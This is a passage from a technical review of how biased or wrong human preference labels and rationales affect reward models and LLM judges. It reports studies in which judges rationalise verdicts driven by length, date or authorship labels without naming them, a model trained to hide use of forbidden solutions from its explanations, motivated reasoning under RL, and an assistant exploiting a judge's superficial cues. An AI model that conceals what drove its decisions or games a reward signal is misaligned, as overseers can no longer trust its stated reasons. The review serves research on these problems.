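*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes the same distinction for labels. It argues that neural networks tolerate a lot of random error, but that a reward model will probably learn a bias that many raters share and that shifts labels in a consistent direction. Even moving a preference probability from 0.50 to 0.53 adds 0.12 to the reward difference in the Bradley-Terry model, and training the assistant can then enlarge the effect. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites earlier work in which RLHF greatly amplified a slight preference for length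 in the data.

Corrections designed for random errors can make this kind of bias worse. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes one called Robust DPO, which assumes that every label has the same probability ε of being reversed:

$$L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\epsilon)\,L(\text{label}) - \epsilon\,L(\text{reversed label})}{1-2\epsilon}$$

If 80% of raters prefer a response and 10% of the labels are then reversed at random, the observed share falls to 74%, and the formula with ε at 0.1 recovers the original 80%. In the invented conflict pairs, however, the observed 80% for the longer response comes from the raters' bias. The same formula would raise that figure to 87.5%, because it assumes that errors pull preferences towards an even split.

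Errors in real preference data are seldom spread evenly. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that the share of wrong labels in public preference datasets ranges from very small to nearly half. It notes that errors are more common on complex or ambiguous prompts, whereas most correction methods assume they are equally common on all prompts.

### What random label errors do to a reward model

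In Wu's choice-blindness experiment, raters defended responses they had rejected. Wu also measured how wrong labels affect a reward model. This second experiment corrupts labels and uses no rationales, so it applies only by analogy to rationales that misdescribe what drove the label.

Wu randomly reversed between 10% and 50% of the labels in Anthropic's public preference data and trained scalar reward models of two sizes on the results. The main measure was the average margin, the reward of the preferred response minus the reward of the other one. Reversing 16.3% of the labels halved the margin in the model with 86 million parameters, and reversing 32.6% halved it in the model with 2 billion. In the smaller model, accuracy fell by only 0.9 points with 10% of labels reversed, by 4.5 points with 30%, and by 17.4 points, to chance, with 50%.

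A reward model can make the same choices with a smaller margin. If 90% of raters prefer a response, the Bradley-Terry model gives a reward difference of 2.20. Reversing 16% of the labels lowers the observed share to 77% and the difference to 1.22, but the same response still gets the higher reward. Wu's results are partly consistent with random error. As more labels were reversed, the model's confident correct predictions fell from 39% of the test set to almost none, while its confident wrong predictions did not increase.

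Accuracy stayed stable, but some individual choices changed. With 10% of labels reversed, the smaller model chose differently from the clean model on 11% of test pairs. Because the net loss in accuracy was small, about 6% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right.

Random errors also made the rewards depend more on length. The Pearson correlation between reward and length rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% of labels reversed. Wu highlights a rise from 0.16 to 0.39 with 50% reversed, but 0.39 is a rank correlation, so the two numbers are not directly comparable. The Pearson correlation at 50% was 0.15.

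The invented dataset suggests one reason random errors can favour length. If we reverse 30% of its labels at random, the share that favour the longer response falls from 95% to 68% when that response is more correct and from 80% to 62% when it is less correct. The length weight falls from 2.17 to 0.62 and the correctness weight from 0.78 to 0.13, so the ratio of the length weight to the correctness weight rises from 2.8 to 4.7. This can't explain the rank correlation at 50%, where the labels contain no information. That correlation presumably comes from the network itself.

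### Errors on close pairs

Wu then reversed 30% of the labels, targeting either the pairs with the smallest margins or those with the largest. Reversing the smallest-margin pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal in both models and changed the smaller model's choice on 40% of test pairs. Reversing the largest-margin pairs left the signal mostly intact in both models and changed the smaller model's choice on 23% of test pairs.

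This is surprising because reversing the clearest pairs should contradict what is easiest for the model to learn. Wu's explanation is that close pairs supply a disproportionate share of the learning signal. If so, misdescription could do more damage than expected from its overall frequency, because raters seem more likely to choose by length when they see little difference in quality. Wu did not test that, and neither targeted condition selected pairs by length.

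Wu used best-of-N selection to test whether the damage would affect an assistant's answers. In this method, a language model writes N responses and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The language model wrote 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. Each corrupted reward model picked from samples of up to 64 responses, and the clean model, trained on unaltered labels, graded the picks. Selecting with the clean model raised the grade by 0.335, while selecting with the model trained with half its labels reversed gave essentially no improvement over a random pick.

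Every corrupted model nevertheless gave its own picks higher scores as N increased. This would happen with any scorer, even a random one, because the highest of 64 scores tends to be higher than the highest of two. A developer who watched only those scores would wrongly conclude that the picks were improving.

The grader had learned from the original human labels, including any preference for length in them. The test can therefore measure how far random errors moved selection away from those labels, but it would not detect a bias that the original raters already had.

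### Wrong rationales in preference training

Just and colleagues tested wrong rationales directly, although a language model wrote them. Their method, RDPO, adds the rationale to the DPO loss as an extra prediction target:

$$L_{\text{RDPO}} = L_{\text{DPO}} - \gamma \ln \pi(\text{rationale} \mid \text{prompt, preference})$$

The constant *γ*, usually set to 2, controls how much the rationale matters. In most experiments, Mistral-7B-Instruct wrote the rationales and was then trained on them, and GPT-4o compared the resulting answers.

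With the original rationales, RDPO beat DPO in more than 60% of comparisons on both the Orca and UltraFeedback datasets. On Orca, RDPO needed 3,000 pairs to reach a 60% win rate against the model before preference training, while DPO needed about 9,000. But for Zephyr-7B-Beta, RDPO with detailed rationales tied DPO, with win rates between 48% and 51%.

The researchers then introduced two kinds of error:

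- **Irrelevant rationales.** They shuffled detailed rationales among the pairs, so that each one described some other pair. The resulting model won less than 1% of comparisons against RDPO with the original rationales, and lost 99%.
- **Opposite rationales.** They negated short, general rationales. The resulting model won 10% and lost 87%.

The experiment did not compare either model with ordinary DPO, so it does not directly show whether a wrong rationale is worse than none. It very probably was worse here, because DPO lost to RDPO by a modest margin, and a model that almost never beats RDPO is unlikely to match DPO.

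If wrong rationales were merely useless, RDPO should have performed about as well as DPO. One likely reason for the collapse is that the same language model learns to write both rationales and answers, so training it on explanations of unrelated pairs may have taught it to ignore the prompt. A separate reward model that never writes answers for users would not have that problem in the same way. In Ludan and colleagues' classification experiments, irrelevant explanations helped slightly.

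Shuffling is also uninformative when a rater always gives the same reason. If every rationale is "the chosen one is more correct", the shuffled dataset is identical to the original. The negated rationales are wrong in a consistent way, but they contradict the label, while a rationale that misdescribes what drove the label still supports it.

Just and colleagues' theory of when rationales help does not account for this kind of error either, because it measures a rationale's value by how much information it adds about the preference beyond the prompt and responses. In the invented conflict pairs, "the chosen one is more correct" would have the maximum value, 0.72 bits, even though it is false in 80% of them.

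The experiments also suggest that a model would learn a repeated reason quickly. The model improved with fewer examples when the rationales were general than when they were detailed, which the researchers attribute to recurring themes such as clarity and conciseness. Rationales also repeatedly call a response "more correct", and a model would presumably learn that reason just as easily when it is false.

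### Did rationales reduce verbosity?

RDPO's answers were much shorter than DPO's, with an average length of 364 against 2,021 after training on Orca and 1,299 against 2,066 after training on UltraFeedback. RDPO's exact-match scores on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, were also slightly higher, at 35.7 against 34.9 for Orca and 33.1 against 31.5 for UltraFeedback.

Much of the change in length probably came from the content of the rationales. Just and colleagues note that answers become much shorter when rationales mention conciseness, and several of their sample rationales criticise the rejected response for unnecessary detail. In Orca, the preferred responses were shorter on average than the rejected ones, at 784 characters against 978. In UltraFeedback they were longer, at 1,305 against 1,124, and the rationales still shortened the answers, though by less than in Orca.

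These results support only the claim that a rationale can reduce verbosity when it praises brevity. A rater who picks the long answer about Canberra and writes "more accurate" gives the model no hint that shorter answers are better. The win rates also call for some caution because GPT-4o was asked which response was more "helpful, harmless, and concise", which favours a method that shortens answers. However, adding rationales also raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that reports results both with and without an adjustment for length.

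### When accurate rationales lower accuracy

Correct rationales can also do harm. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, trained LLaMA-2-7B on 18 tasks, once with answers alone and once with a rationale before each answer. GPT-3.5 wrote the rationales, and the researchers kept only those that led to the correct answer. GPT-4o later judged 359 of 360 sampled rationales helpful, and a human reviewer disagreed with it about the remaining one.

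Rationales raised accuracy by more than 40 points on each of the four math tasks but lowered it on 11 of the 18 tasks. Accuracy fell by 9.2 points on a task of judging whether two questions mean the same thing. Harder tasks generally gained more. Comparing two chat responses may resemble either kind of task, depending on whether the rater must check a calculation or only judge the tone.

To find the cause of the losses, the researchers replaced each rationale with meaningless tokens of the same length. The losses disappeared, so the content of the rationales had caused them, not the format or the extra computation. They also examined 100 questions that only the model trained without rationales got right. The model trained with rationales had written an illogical rationale in 57 cases, missed the point in 18, and only restated the problem in 23. A model can therefore learn from good rationales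 and still write bad ones that lead it to the wrong answer.

Rationales improved calibration more often than accuracy. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Zhu and colleagues found that training on answers alone made the model overconfident, and that rationales reduced this overconfidence on 12 of the 18 tasks. On the five tasks that improved most, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.51 with answers alone and 0.06 with rationales. Calibration and accuracy tended to improve or worsen together across tasks.

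Better calibration would not necessarily make a reward model less biased. In the invented conflict pairs, a judge that gives the longer response an 80% chance is perfectly calibrated to the raters' labels but badly overconfident about correctness, because the longer response is never the more correct one.

### Training on corrupted reasoning

Recent experiments on math and logic problems show that models can learn from training examples with many errors in the text before the answer. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025), corrupting 70% of the digits in the training examples lowered average accuracy by only 4.3 points, and training only on examples that reached a wrong final answer lowered it by 3.2. The structure of the reasoning mattered more than whether each step was right.

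*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, 2025) trained models from scratch on reasoning unrelated to the accompanying problem. These models solved about as many problems as models trained on correct reasoning, and did better on unfamiliar kinds of problem. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found a similar result on grade-school math, but only for problems like those in training. Models trained on reasoning swapped in from other problems answered 82% of these correctly, but only 16% to 20% of problems longer than those they had trained on, about what they would get by always answering zero.

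The two studies used different tasks, which may explain why they disagree about unfamiliar problems. Both still give reason to doubt that we can learn much about a judge's rationales from its accuracy on ordinary test pairs. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), small models trained on incorrect reasoning with correct answers often produced the same combination, in 71.5% of cases on one dataset. In another setting, though, incorrect reasoning made the answers worse too.

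Who wrote the reasoning can matter more than whether it is correct. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that a model trained on a stronger language model's reasoning could perform better than one trained on correct human reasoning, even when the stronger model's reasoning ended in a wrong answer. The poor results from imitating human justifications in HelpSteer2-Preference might therefore be due to how people write rather than to errors in the justifications.

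Human rationales can also fail by leaving things out. In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) gave a trained model only the sentences that people had highlighted as relevant to a question. The model was 74% accurate on these sentences, compared with 68% on the full text. The advantage disappeared once the researchers removed about 40% of the highlighted words, whereas adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm. In about 7% of cases, the model answered correctly from the full text but incorrectly from the highlighted sentences.

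In most of these experiments the final answers were correct, so a model could learn the task from them and ignore the bad reasoning. It can't do this when length drove the label, because the label and the rationale both favour the longer response. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) uses a design that could separate the two effects. It pairs wrong reasoning with right answers, right reasoning with wrong answers, and wrong reasoning with wrong answers, at ten corruption rates. A version for preferences would also have to make the errors more common when the longer response is worse.

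### When "noise" is the right word

Careless mistakes, such as attaching a rationale to the wrong pair or confusing the two responses, can be called noise if they are about as common whichever response is longer. More data or agreement among several raters should then help, although Wu's results suggest that the model may rely more on length in the meantime. The RDPO experiment shows that even random errors can do a lot of harm when the model has to imitate the rationales.

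Calling wrong rationales noise is misleading when raters share a habit, because averaging their judgements does not remove the error they share. Errors can also be concentrated in one kind of pair even when the overall error rate is low. If 10% of the rationales in a dataset were false and all of them fell in conflict pairs, which made up 15% of the data, two-thirds of the rationales in those pairs would be false.

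The view that wrong rationales only add noise is also misleading for rationales that describe the responses accurately but misstate what drove the rater's choice. Such rationales are still sound training data about correctness.

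## Do judges learn to give plausible rationales for biased verdicts?

Language models used as judges already give plausible rationales for biased verdicts, even without training on human rationales that misdescribe what drove the label. It is less certain whether preference training makes them do this more, because the relevant experiments either test models that are already trained or train on labels whose causes are unknown.

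Suppose a judge picks the long answer about Canberra because of its length. It might truthfully praise the extra background on the city, or falsely claim that the answer gives the right date. *Biases in the Blind Spot*, a 2026 paper, uses the term "unverbalized bias" for a factor that systematically affects a model's decisions but never appears among its stated reasons. Length would be unverbalized in both rationales, but only the second is false. Showing that a judge *learned* to omit or invent reasons also requires comparing its rationales before and after training.

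### Labels that change the verdict but not the reasons

The best evidence of omission comes from experiments that attach a label to a response without changing its text. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) asked GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash to judge 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. A line below each pair labeled each response, for example as written in 2025 or in 1950. Each model named the better response and gave a brief reason. The researchers then swapped the labels and asked again.

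GPT-4o chose the first answer to a factual question 72% of the time when that answer was labeled 2025 and the second was labeled 1950, and 42% of the time when the labels were swapped. Because the texts were the same in both conditions and the judge's output involved no random sampling, swapping the dates must have reversed at least 30 of the 100 verdicts. Gemini's rate fell from 58% to 42%. Authorship labels had similar effects. GPT-4o chose the first answer 62% of the time when it was credited to an expert and the second to an unknown source, and 44% of the time when those labels were swapped.

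The rationales cited qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness, and none mentioned a label. In at least 30 pairs, then, GPT-4o justified preferring one answer and later the other, although neither had changed.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, extended the test to six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The table gives their results for stories. A shift is the percentage-point change in how often a judge chose the first story when the labels were swapped.

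| Judge | Shift towards "2025" | Rationales mentioning the date | Shift towards "educated" | Rationales mentioning education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 9 | 1% | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 31 | 0% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 | 5% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 71 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama3-70B | 14 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

Mentioning a label did not stop it from affecting the verdict. On factual questions, Qwen3 mentioned the date in 57% of its rationales and Gemma in 46%, yet their verdicts still shifted by 32 and 37 points. A mention also did not show that the label mattered. Qwen3 mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its rationales on factual questions, but swapping those labels shifted its verdicts by only 3 points. Reversals in opposite directions cancel out in this measure, so ethnicity may have affected more verdicts than that.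 Gender had little effect on any judge, and no rationale mentioned it.

A judge that uses these labels is not necessarily biased, because some of them are reasonable evidence. A 1950 answer to a science question may well be out of date, and an expert is more likely to be right. The judge's rationale still omits something that decided the verdict. The prompt may have encouraged this omission by asking for a brief reason and instructing the judge to consider correctness and clarity, much as annotation guidelines specify acceptable reasons for human raters.

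A more important limitation is that the judges gave the verdict before the rationale, so the rationale could not have influenced it. Con-J, the judge that resisted biased math data, writes its rationale first and might do better. The judges were also models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

Judges already mention length so rarely that training on rationales that misdescribe what drove the label could hardly lower the rate further. An experiment that only counted these mentions might therefore find no effect, even if the judge had come to rely on length much more.

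### Padding and a confident tone

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested cues closer to the ones that sway human raters. Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters acted as judges, comparing two summaries of the same document. In most tests, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other. The judges could declare a tie, but with the standard prompt they almost always chose a winner and explained why it was better, like the people who found differences between identical pairs of stockings.

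The researchers then padded one summary with redundant text, or rewrote it in a more assertive tone without changing the facts, to see whether judges would describe the added length as detail and the assertive tone as precision.

| Cue added to one summary | Verdicts that moved towards it | Explanations whose language matched the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant text | 4% to 11% | 30% to 55% |
| Assertive tone | 4% to 11% | 48% to 67% |

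The ranges cover the five judges with the standard prompt. The judges were more susceptible to padding when the prompt named accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency as criteria. Padding then changed 9% to 14% of verdicts, and 48% to 70% of explanations used language that matched it. One possible reason is that criteria such as completeness let a judge describe length in acceptable terms.

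The explanations followed the cues much more often than the verdicts did, but Tapwal and colleagues do not report how often explanations used the same language when neither summary had been altered. Some praise for detail or precision is normal, so the missing baseline weakens the comparison. They also scored the wording automatically and give no confidence intervals.

Another of their findings is hard to interpret. When they attached misleading labels about which kind of system had written each summary, the explanations changed even where the verdict didn't, by an average distance of roughly 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their formula converts each explanation into a vector and gives 0.5 when the two vectors are unrelated, so 0.75 would mean that the vectors point in largely opposite directions. That is unlikely for two comments on the same summaries. The figure may instead be the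 share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold, which the researchers also define. For padding, the distance was a more believable 0.14 to 0.18.

These experiments are better evidence that judges leave out what drove the verdict than that they make up false reasons, because nobody checked whether the stated reasons were true. Claims such as "clearer" and "more complete" are also hard to check. Calling redundant text "more detailed" is close to false, since the text adds no information. The clearest example of a made-up reason so far is Con-J's description of a miscalculated answer as accurate, but its verdict in that case was correct.

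### What outcome-only training does to rationales

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang and colleagues measured how a judge's rationales changed when it was trained on human preferences and rewarded only for its verdict (outcome-only training). Rationale consistency, the share of the human rater's stated points that the judge recovered, fell from 0.25 to 0.21. On creative writing, which a different group of annotators had labelled, it fell from 0.24 to 0.17. Every judge had to list the same number of reasons in these tests, so shorter lists do not explain the drop.

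The judge's reward for correct verdicts still rose almost exactly as fast as that of a second judge whose rationales were also checked. Wang and colleagues conclude that checking a response carefully takes a lot of effort and barely improves the reward, so training replaces it with cues that take less effort.

Researchers sorted the judge's reasons into three kinds. Some cited specific evidence, such as the location of an error. Others named a criterion without evidence, such as "the code has a logical error". The rest were generic, such as "Response B is more detailed". Before training, most reasons cited specific evidence. Outcome-only training made the other two kinds more common.

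Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, labelled flaws in each reason. The share that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. Reasons that concerned only style also became more common, as did reasons that nobody could verify from the responses. Wang and colleagues suggest that the judge often picks a winner first and then praises it. That would be rationalisation, but one-sided praise does not prove it, because a judge could compare two responses properly and then write only about the better one.

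Wang and colleagues call this problem "deceptive alignment", meaning matching the right label for the wrong reasons. The term more commonly refers to a model that behaves well in training so it can pursue other goals later, and they have no evidence of that.

A second test of outcome-only training gave mixed results. Lai and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen3 and measured spurious correctness, the share of label-matching verdicts whose rationale does not match a reference.

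| Judge and test set | Label accuracy before | Label accuracy after | Spurious correctness before | Spurious correctness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, HelpSteer3 | 74.1 | 75.5 | 40.0 | 46.9 |
| 14B, RewardBench 2 | 87.9 | 88.1 | 20.1 | 29.0 |
| 14B, PPE-Preference | 65.2 | 65.7 | 36.9 | 45.7 |
| 8B, HelpSteer3 | 72.9 | 72.9 | 45.8 | 44.6 |
| 8B, RewardBench 2 | 82.7 | 89.2 | 24.6 | 25.9 |
| 8B, PPE-Preference | 62.2 | 63.7 | 45.2 | 47.4 |

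The larger judge's rationales became clearly worse on all three test sets. The smaller judge's rationales hardly changed, and on RewardBench 2 the share of pairs for which it gave a correct verdict with a matching rationale rose from 62.4% to 66.1%, because its accuracy had improved. Lai and colleagues say their results confirm that outcome-only training encourages superficial judgement, but only the 14B results strongly support this.

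Both studies count a rationale as worse when it differs more from what a human or a stronger model wrote. That standard may be misleading when length drove the labels. Wang and colleagues count a reason about length as a "style only" flaw, but a judge that has learned to prefer longer responses gives the real reason for its verdict when it writes "Response B is longer". Outcome-only training doesn't reward hiding that reason, since "longer" and "more accurate" earn the same reward if the verdict matches the label. Some of the increase in shallow reasons could therefore come from rationales becoming more accurate about what drives the verdicts. This is an inference, and neither study varied the length of the responses to test whether the verdicts changed.

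The vague criterion is more worrying for the same reason. A judge that writes "the code has a logical error" without locating one resembles the rater who writes "more accurate" about the long answer. Both give an acceptable reason but nothing a reader can check.

### Equal accuracy, different assistants

Poor rationales would matter less if training on the judge's verdicts still produced a good assistant. Lai and colleagues compared RRM-32B, a model trained as a judge, with the general-purpose Qwen3-14B. The models were almost equally accurate but differed greatly in spurious correctness.

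| Test set | Label accuracy, RRM-32B | Label accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Spurious correctness, RRM-32B | Spurious correctness, Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.7 | 74.1 | 59.0 | 40.0 |
| RewardBench 2 | 88.5 | 87.9 | 36.7 | 20.1 |
| PPE-Preference | 65.1 | 65.2 | 62.4 | 36.9 |

They then used each judge to train a separate copy of Qwen3-8B. The judge compared each of the copy's answers with a reference answer from another model, and the copy received a reward of 1 if the judge preferred its answer and −1 if not. The copy also received −1 if its answer was too much longer than the reference. The limit was between 40% and 60% longer, depending on the reference's length.

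The reward rose steadily in both runs. With Qwen3-14B as judge, the copy's average score over eight benchmarks increased from 53.9 to 59.1, but with RRM-32B, its performance collapsed. The length limit prevented the copy from raising its reward just by writing ever longer answers, so it probably exploited something else that RRM-32B scored highly. Lai and colleagues think it learned to exploit the superficial cues in the judge's rationales, but they do not identify which ones.

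This comparison involves only two judges, which differ in size and training as well as in their rationales. For broader evidence, Lai and colleagues correlated several judges' benchmark scores with the performance of assistants trained with those judges. On HelpSteer3, label accuracy correlated with the assistants' performance at only 0.37, while the share of pairs with both a correct verdict and a matching rationale correlated at 0.95.

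RRM-32B seems to account for most of that difference. Recalculating from the published averages for the other six judges raises the correlation for label accuracy to 0.81, compared with 0.90 for the stricter score. Both numbers are uncertain with so few judges, and two of the six had been trained to match reference rationales. The rationales may still have revealed a problem with RRM-32B that its label accuracy did not show, but the evidence that they generally predict an assistant's performance better than label accuracy does is much weaker than the gap between 0.95 and 0.37 suggests.

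The rates of spurious correctness depend on Gemini-3-Pro, which wrote the reference rationales and also decided whether each judge's rationale matched them. Its own rate on HelpSteer3 was 5.6%, the lowest of any model, perhaps partly because it agrees with itself. Human annotators checked its decisions on 53 cases, all from Qwen3-14B, and largely agreed with them (an F1 score of 0.90). But it was told to fail any rationale that was too vague or missed the main point of the reference. The 59% for RRM-32B therefore includes vague rationales, false ones and possibly some valid alternatives, and we can't tell how many were rationalisations.

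An assistant can still improve when trained with a judge that gives poor rationales. When Wang and colleagues trained an assistant with their outcome-only judge, its score rose from 41.1 to 62.0 on the creative writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark and from 12.6 to 19.1 on hard prompts.

### When the explanation also earns reward

A model has a stronger incentive to hide a cue when the reward depends on how its explanation reads. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, gave Llama-3.1-8B math problems and a "math book" containing the solutions, with instructions not to use them. A reward model gave high scores to correct answers but lower ones if the explanation mentioned using the book. The reward model received only the text, so it could not detect use of the book that the explanation left out.

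When the reward model picked the best of 16 responses, accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of explanations that mentioned the solutions fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. Higher accuracy alone does not mean more copying, because picking the best of 16 also favours correct answers the model reached without copying.

The clearer evidence comes from further training. Ferreira and colleagues trained the model on the reward model's choices and then tested it with and without the forbidden information. They also used a second task, in which the model had to choose a pronoun for a sentence that mentioned a profession while avoiding gender stereotypes. In seven of eight comparisons across the two tasks, the information affected the trained model's answers more than the original model's. The trained model did not mention the information correspondingly more often, and in some comparisons it mentioned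 it less often.

This is probably the closest evidence that training can teach a model to omit what drove its answer, although the models were answering questions, not judging responses. It suggests that a judge would learn to omit length if training penalised rationales that mention it. Outcome-only training does not penalise them. A further inference is that a judge trained to imitate raters' rationales may also learn to omit length, because raters who choose by length but write "more accurate" never show it a rationale that mentions length.

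### Reasoning towards a rewarded verdict

The biased reasoning in a judge's rationale might also be what actually produces the verdict. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, distinguish unfaithful reasoning, which does not reflect how the model reached its answer, from motivated reasoning, which works towards a conclusion fixed in advance. Motivated reasoning can accurately record how the model reached its answer, but it exaggerates the arguments for one side and plays down the others.

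They tested whether reinforcement learning produces it without any reward for the content of the reasoning. In four of their five settings, Llama 3 8B learned to recommend one kind of option, such as a smaller immediate payoff over a larger delayed one. It gained a point for recommending the favoured option and lost a small amount for incorrect formatting. In the fifth, the reward favoured complying with harmful requests. After training, the researchers gave the model written principles that called for the opposite behaviour.

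As training went on, the model increasingly disobeyed the principles and misread them in its reasoning to justify doing so. In one example, the principles required it to recommend the option with the greatest long-term benefit. It instead recommended the immediate payoff, misinterpreting a principle about helpfulness and adding, "I may not even need it in a year".

Another language model scored how motivated the reasoning was on a five-point scale. One of the researchers scored 50 of the same examples, and the two scores were within a point of each other in 46. The main prompt may have encouraged rationalisation, because in the four choice settings it asked the model to give its preferred answer before working through the principles. Without that request, the model followed the principles more often and the increase in motivated reasoning was less smooth. Howe and Carroll also trained only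 one small model and ran each experiment once.

Their setup resembles a common way of using a judge. Suppose a developer trains a judge on labels that favour length, then gives it guidelines that put correctness first. The short answer about Canberra is better under the guidelines, but the judge has been trained to prefer the long one. If judges behave as Howe and Carroll's model did, the judge will choose the long answer and stretch the meaning of correctness to fit, perhaps by counting the extra history as accuracy or treating the wrong date as a minor slip. This would not require human rationales, but rationales that call the longer answer "more correct" could make it easier by giving the judge a reading of the guidelines that favours the long answer.

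## What happens when a judge is rewarded for matching the rater's rationale?

In most published experiments, judges became more accurate when their reward also depended on matching a reference rationale. But on a pair like the two answers about Canberra, the same reward could favour a judge that picks the long answer and calls it more accurate. Which outcome occurs depends on whether a judge can give the rater's reason without checking that it is true.

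### Four reward formulas

The four methods below train a generative judge by reinforcement learning. The judge writes judgements of a pair of responses, and training makes a judgement more likely if its reward is higher than expected. Outcome-only training gives a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang and colleagues multiply that reward by a score for the rationale. A language model first splits the human rationale into a checklist of *n* separate points. Another model then decides which of the judge's reasons match a point, and each reason can match only one. If *m*ₖ is 1 when the judge's *k*th reason matches and 0 otherwise, and *P*ₖ is the share of its first *k* reasons that match, the reward is

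$$R = R_{\text{outcome}} \times \frac{1}{n}\sum_k P_k \, m_k$$

Suppose the rater made four points and the judge lists five reasons. If the judge's first and third reasons match the rater's points, its rationale scores (1 + 2/3)/4, or 0.42. If its fourth and fifth reasons match instead, the rationale scores (1/4 + 2/5)/4, or 0.16. The judge therefore scores higher when it lists the rater's reasons first.

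R-Align, by Lai and colleagues, is stricter:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the verdict matches the label and the rationale passes} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A checking model picks out the decisive factors in a reference rationale and passes the judge's rationale only if it identifies them.

RM-NLHF, short for reward modeling from natural language human feedback, comes from a different group of Wang and colleagues. It keeps the outcome reward and adds a bonus:

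$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the format is invalid} \\ 0 & \text{if the verdict does not match the label} \\ 1 + \lambda B & \text{if it does} \end{cases}$$

*B* is 1 if the main arguments in the judge's rationale are similar enough to those in the human critique, and 0 otherwise. The constant λ, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bonus. For pairs without a human critique, a helper model predicts the bonus. The researchers keep updating this model as the judge changes.

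EnGRICH, by Li and colleagues, has the same structure but replaces *B* with a graded score. A helper model writes a checklist for each pair, and a second helper marks each point as matched, missing or misstated in the judge's rationale. With *m*, *u* and *e* points of each kind, the score is

$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

A rationale that covers three points, leaves out one and misstates another scores 6/9, or 0.67. The checklist writer's only input is the prompt and the two responses. It learns what to check from 12,000 human critiques, so it can also write checklists for pairs that no human has explained.

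### What a length-driven label would reward

The calculations in this part are analysis, not results from these papers. Suppose the rater prefers the long answer about Canberra because it is long but gives "more accurate" as the reason, and a developer uses that phrase unchanged as the reference.

| The judge's verdict and reason | Outcome-only | Product rule or R-Align | RM-NLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
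| The long answer wins because it is more accurate | 1 | 1 | 1 + λ |
| The short answer wins because it is more accurate | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The long answer wins because it is longer | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Every method that checks the rationale rewards the first judgement most, even though it is false. The second judgement is true but receives no reward. The third names what drove the rater's choice, and it receives full reward only under outcome-only training. EnGRICH would give the same rewards as RM-NLHF if the only point on its checklist were that the long answer is more accurate.

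Suppose the judge writes eight judgements of this pair. Four choose the short answer, two choose the long answer and admit that length is the reason, and two choose the long answer and falsely cite accuracy. Under outcome-only training, the average reward is 0.5, and all four judgements for the long answer score above it. Under the product rule, the average is 0.25, and only the two that falsely cite accuracy score above it. Training on this pair with the product rule would make the judge more likely to give the false rationale, and less likely to admit that it prefers length or to choose the short answer.

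Over a whole dataset, the rewards depend on how closely the judge's reasons are tied to its verdicts. The table gives the average reward per pair for three judges on the invented 1,000 pairs. In those pairs, raters chose the longer response 890 times and the more correct one 650 times, and always wrote "more correct" as their reason.

| What the judge does | Outcome-only | Product rule or R-Align | RM-NLHF with λ = 0.5 |
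|---|---|---|---|
| Follows correctness and cites correctness | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| Follows length and cites length | 0.89 | 0 | 0.89 |
| Follows length and cites correctness | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.34 |

Rewarding a judge for matching the rater's rationale corrects the bias only if it is difficult to cite correctness falsely, and with a phrase as vague as "more correct" it is very easy. A judge that follows length and cites correctness earns more than one that follows correctness or one that openly follows length. If judges could cite only what they had used, matching would correct the bias, because the judge that follows correctness would earn more than the one that openly follows length, under the product rule and under any bonus above about 0.37.

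EnGRICH has another step that depends on the label. When every judgement of a pair contradicts the label, they all earn zero, so the comparison provides no training signal. Li and colleagues then show the judge one of its own judgements with the checklist and ask for a revision, without saying which response the rater preferred. They keep the revision only if it matches the label. If the judge had correctly chosen the short answer about Canberra eight times, only a revision that switched to the long answer could enter training.

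### Why specific rationales are harder to fake

Wang and colleagues try to keep phrases like "more accurate" out of the reference by instructing the model that writes the checklist to keep specific points that the responses support and drop vague ones. If no specific points remain, the checklist is empty, and the pair can't supply a rationale reward because the product rule divides by the number of points.

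The judge faces a similar test, in which a reason scores zero if it only states which response is better. R-Align's checking model also rejects vague statements such as "A is more detailed than B". A judge that favors longer responses can therefore no longer earn full reward by writing "more accurate" every time. It has to find the particular fault the rater found, which usually requires reading both responses closely.

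The trained judges gave more specific reasons. Under the product rule, 98.7% of the judge's reasons cited specific evidence, and bare claims that one response was more correct almost disappeared. One-sided praise, which had become much more common under outcome-only training, fell to 0.05% of reasons. Rationale consistency rose from 0.25 before training to 0.37. On creative writing, consistency rose only slightly, to 0.25, but outcome-only training had lowered it.

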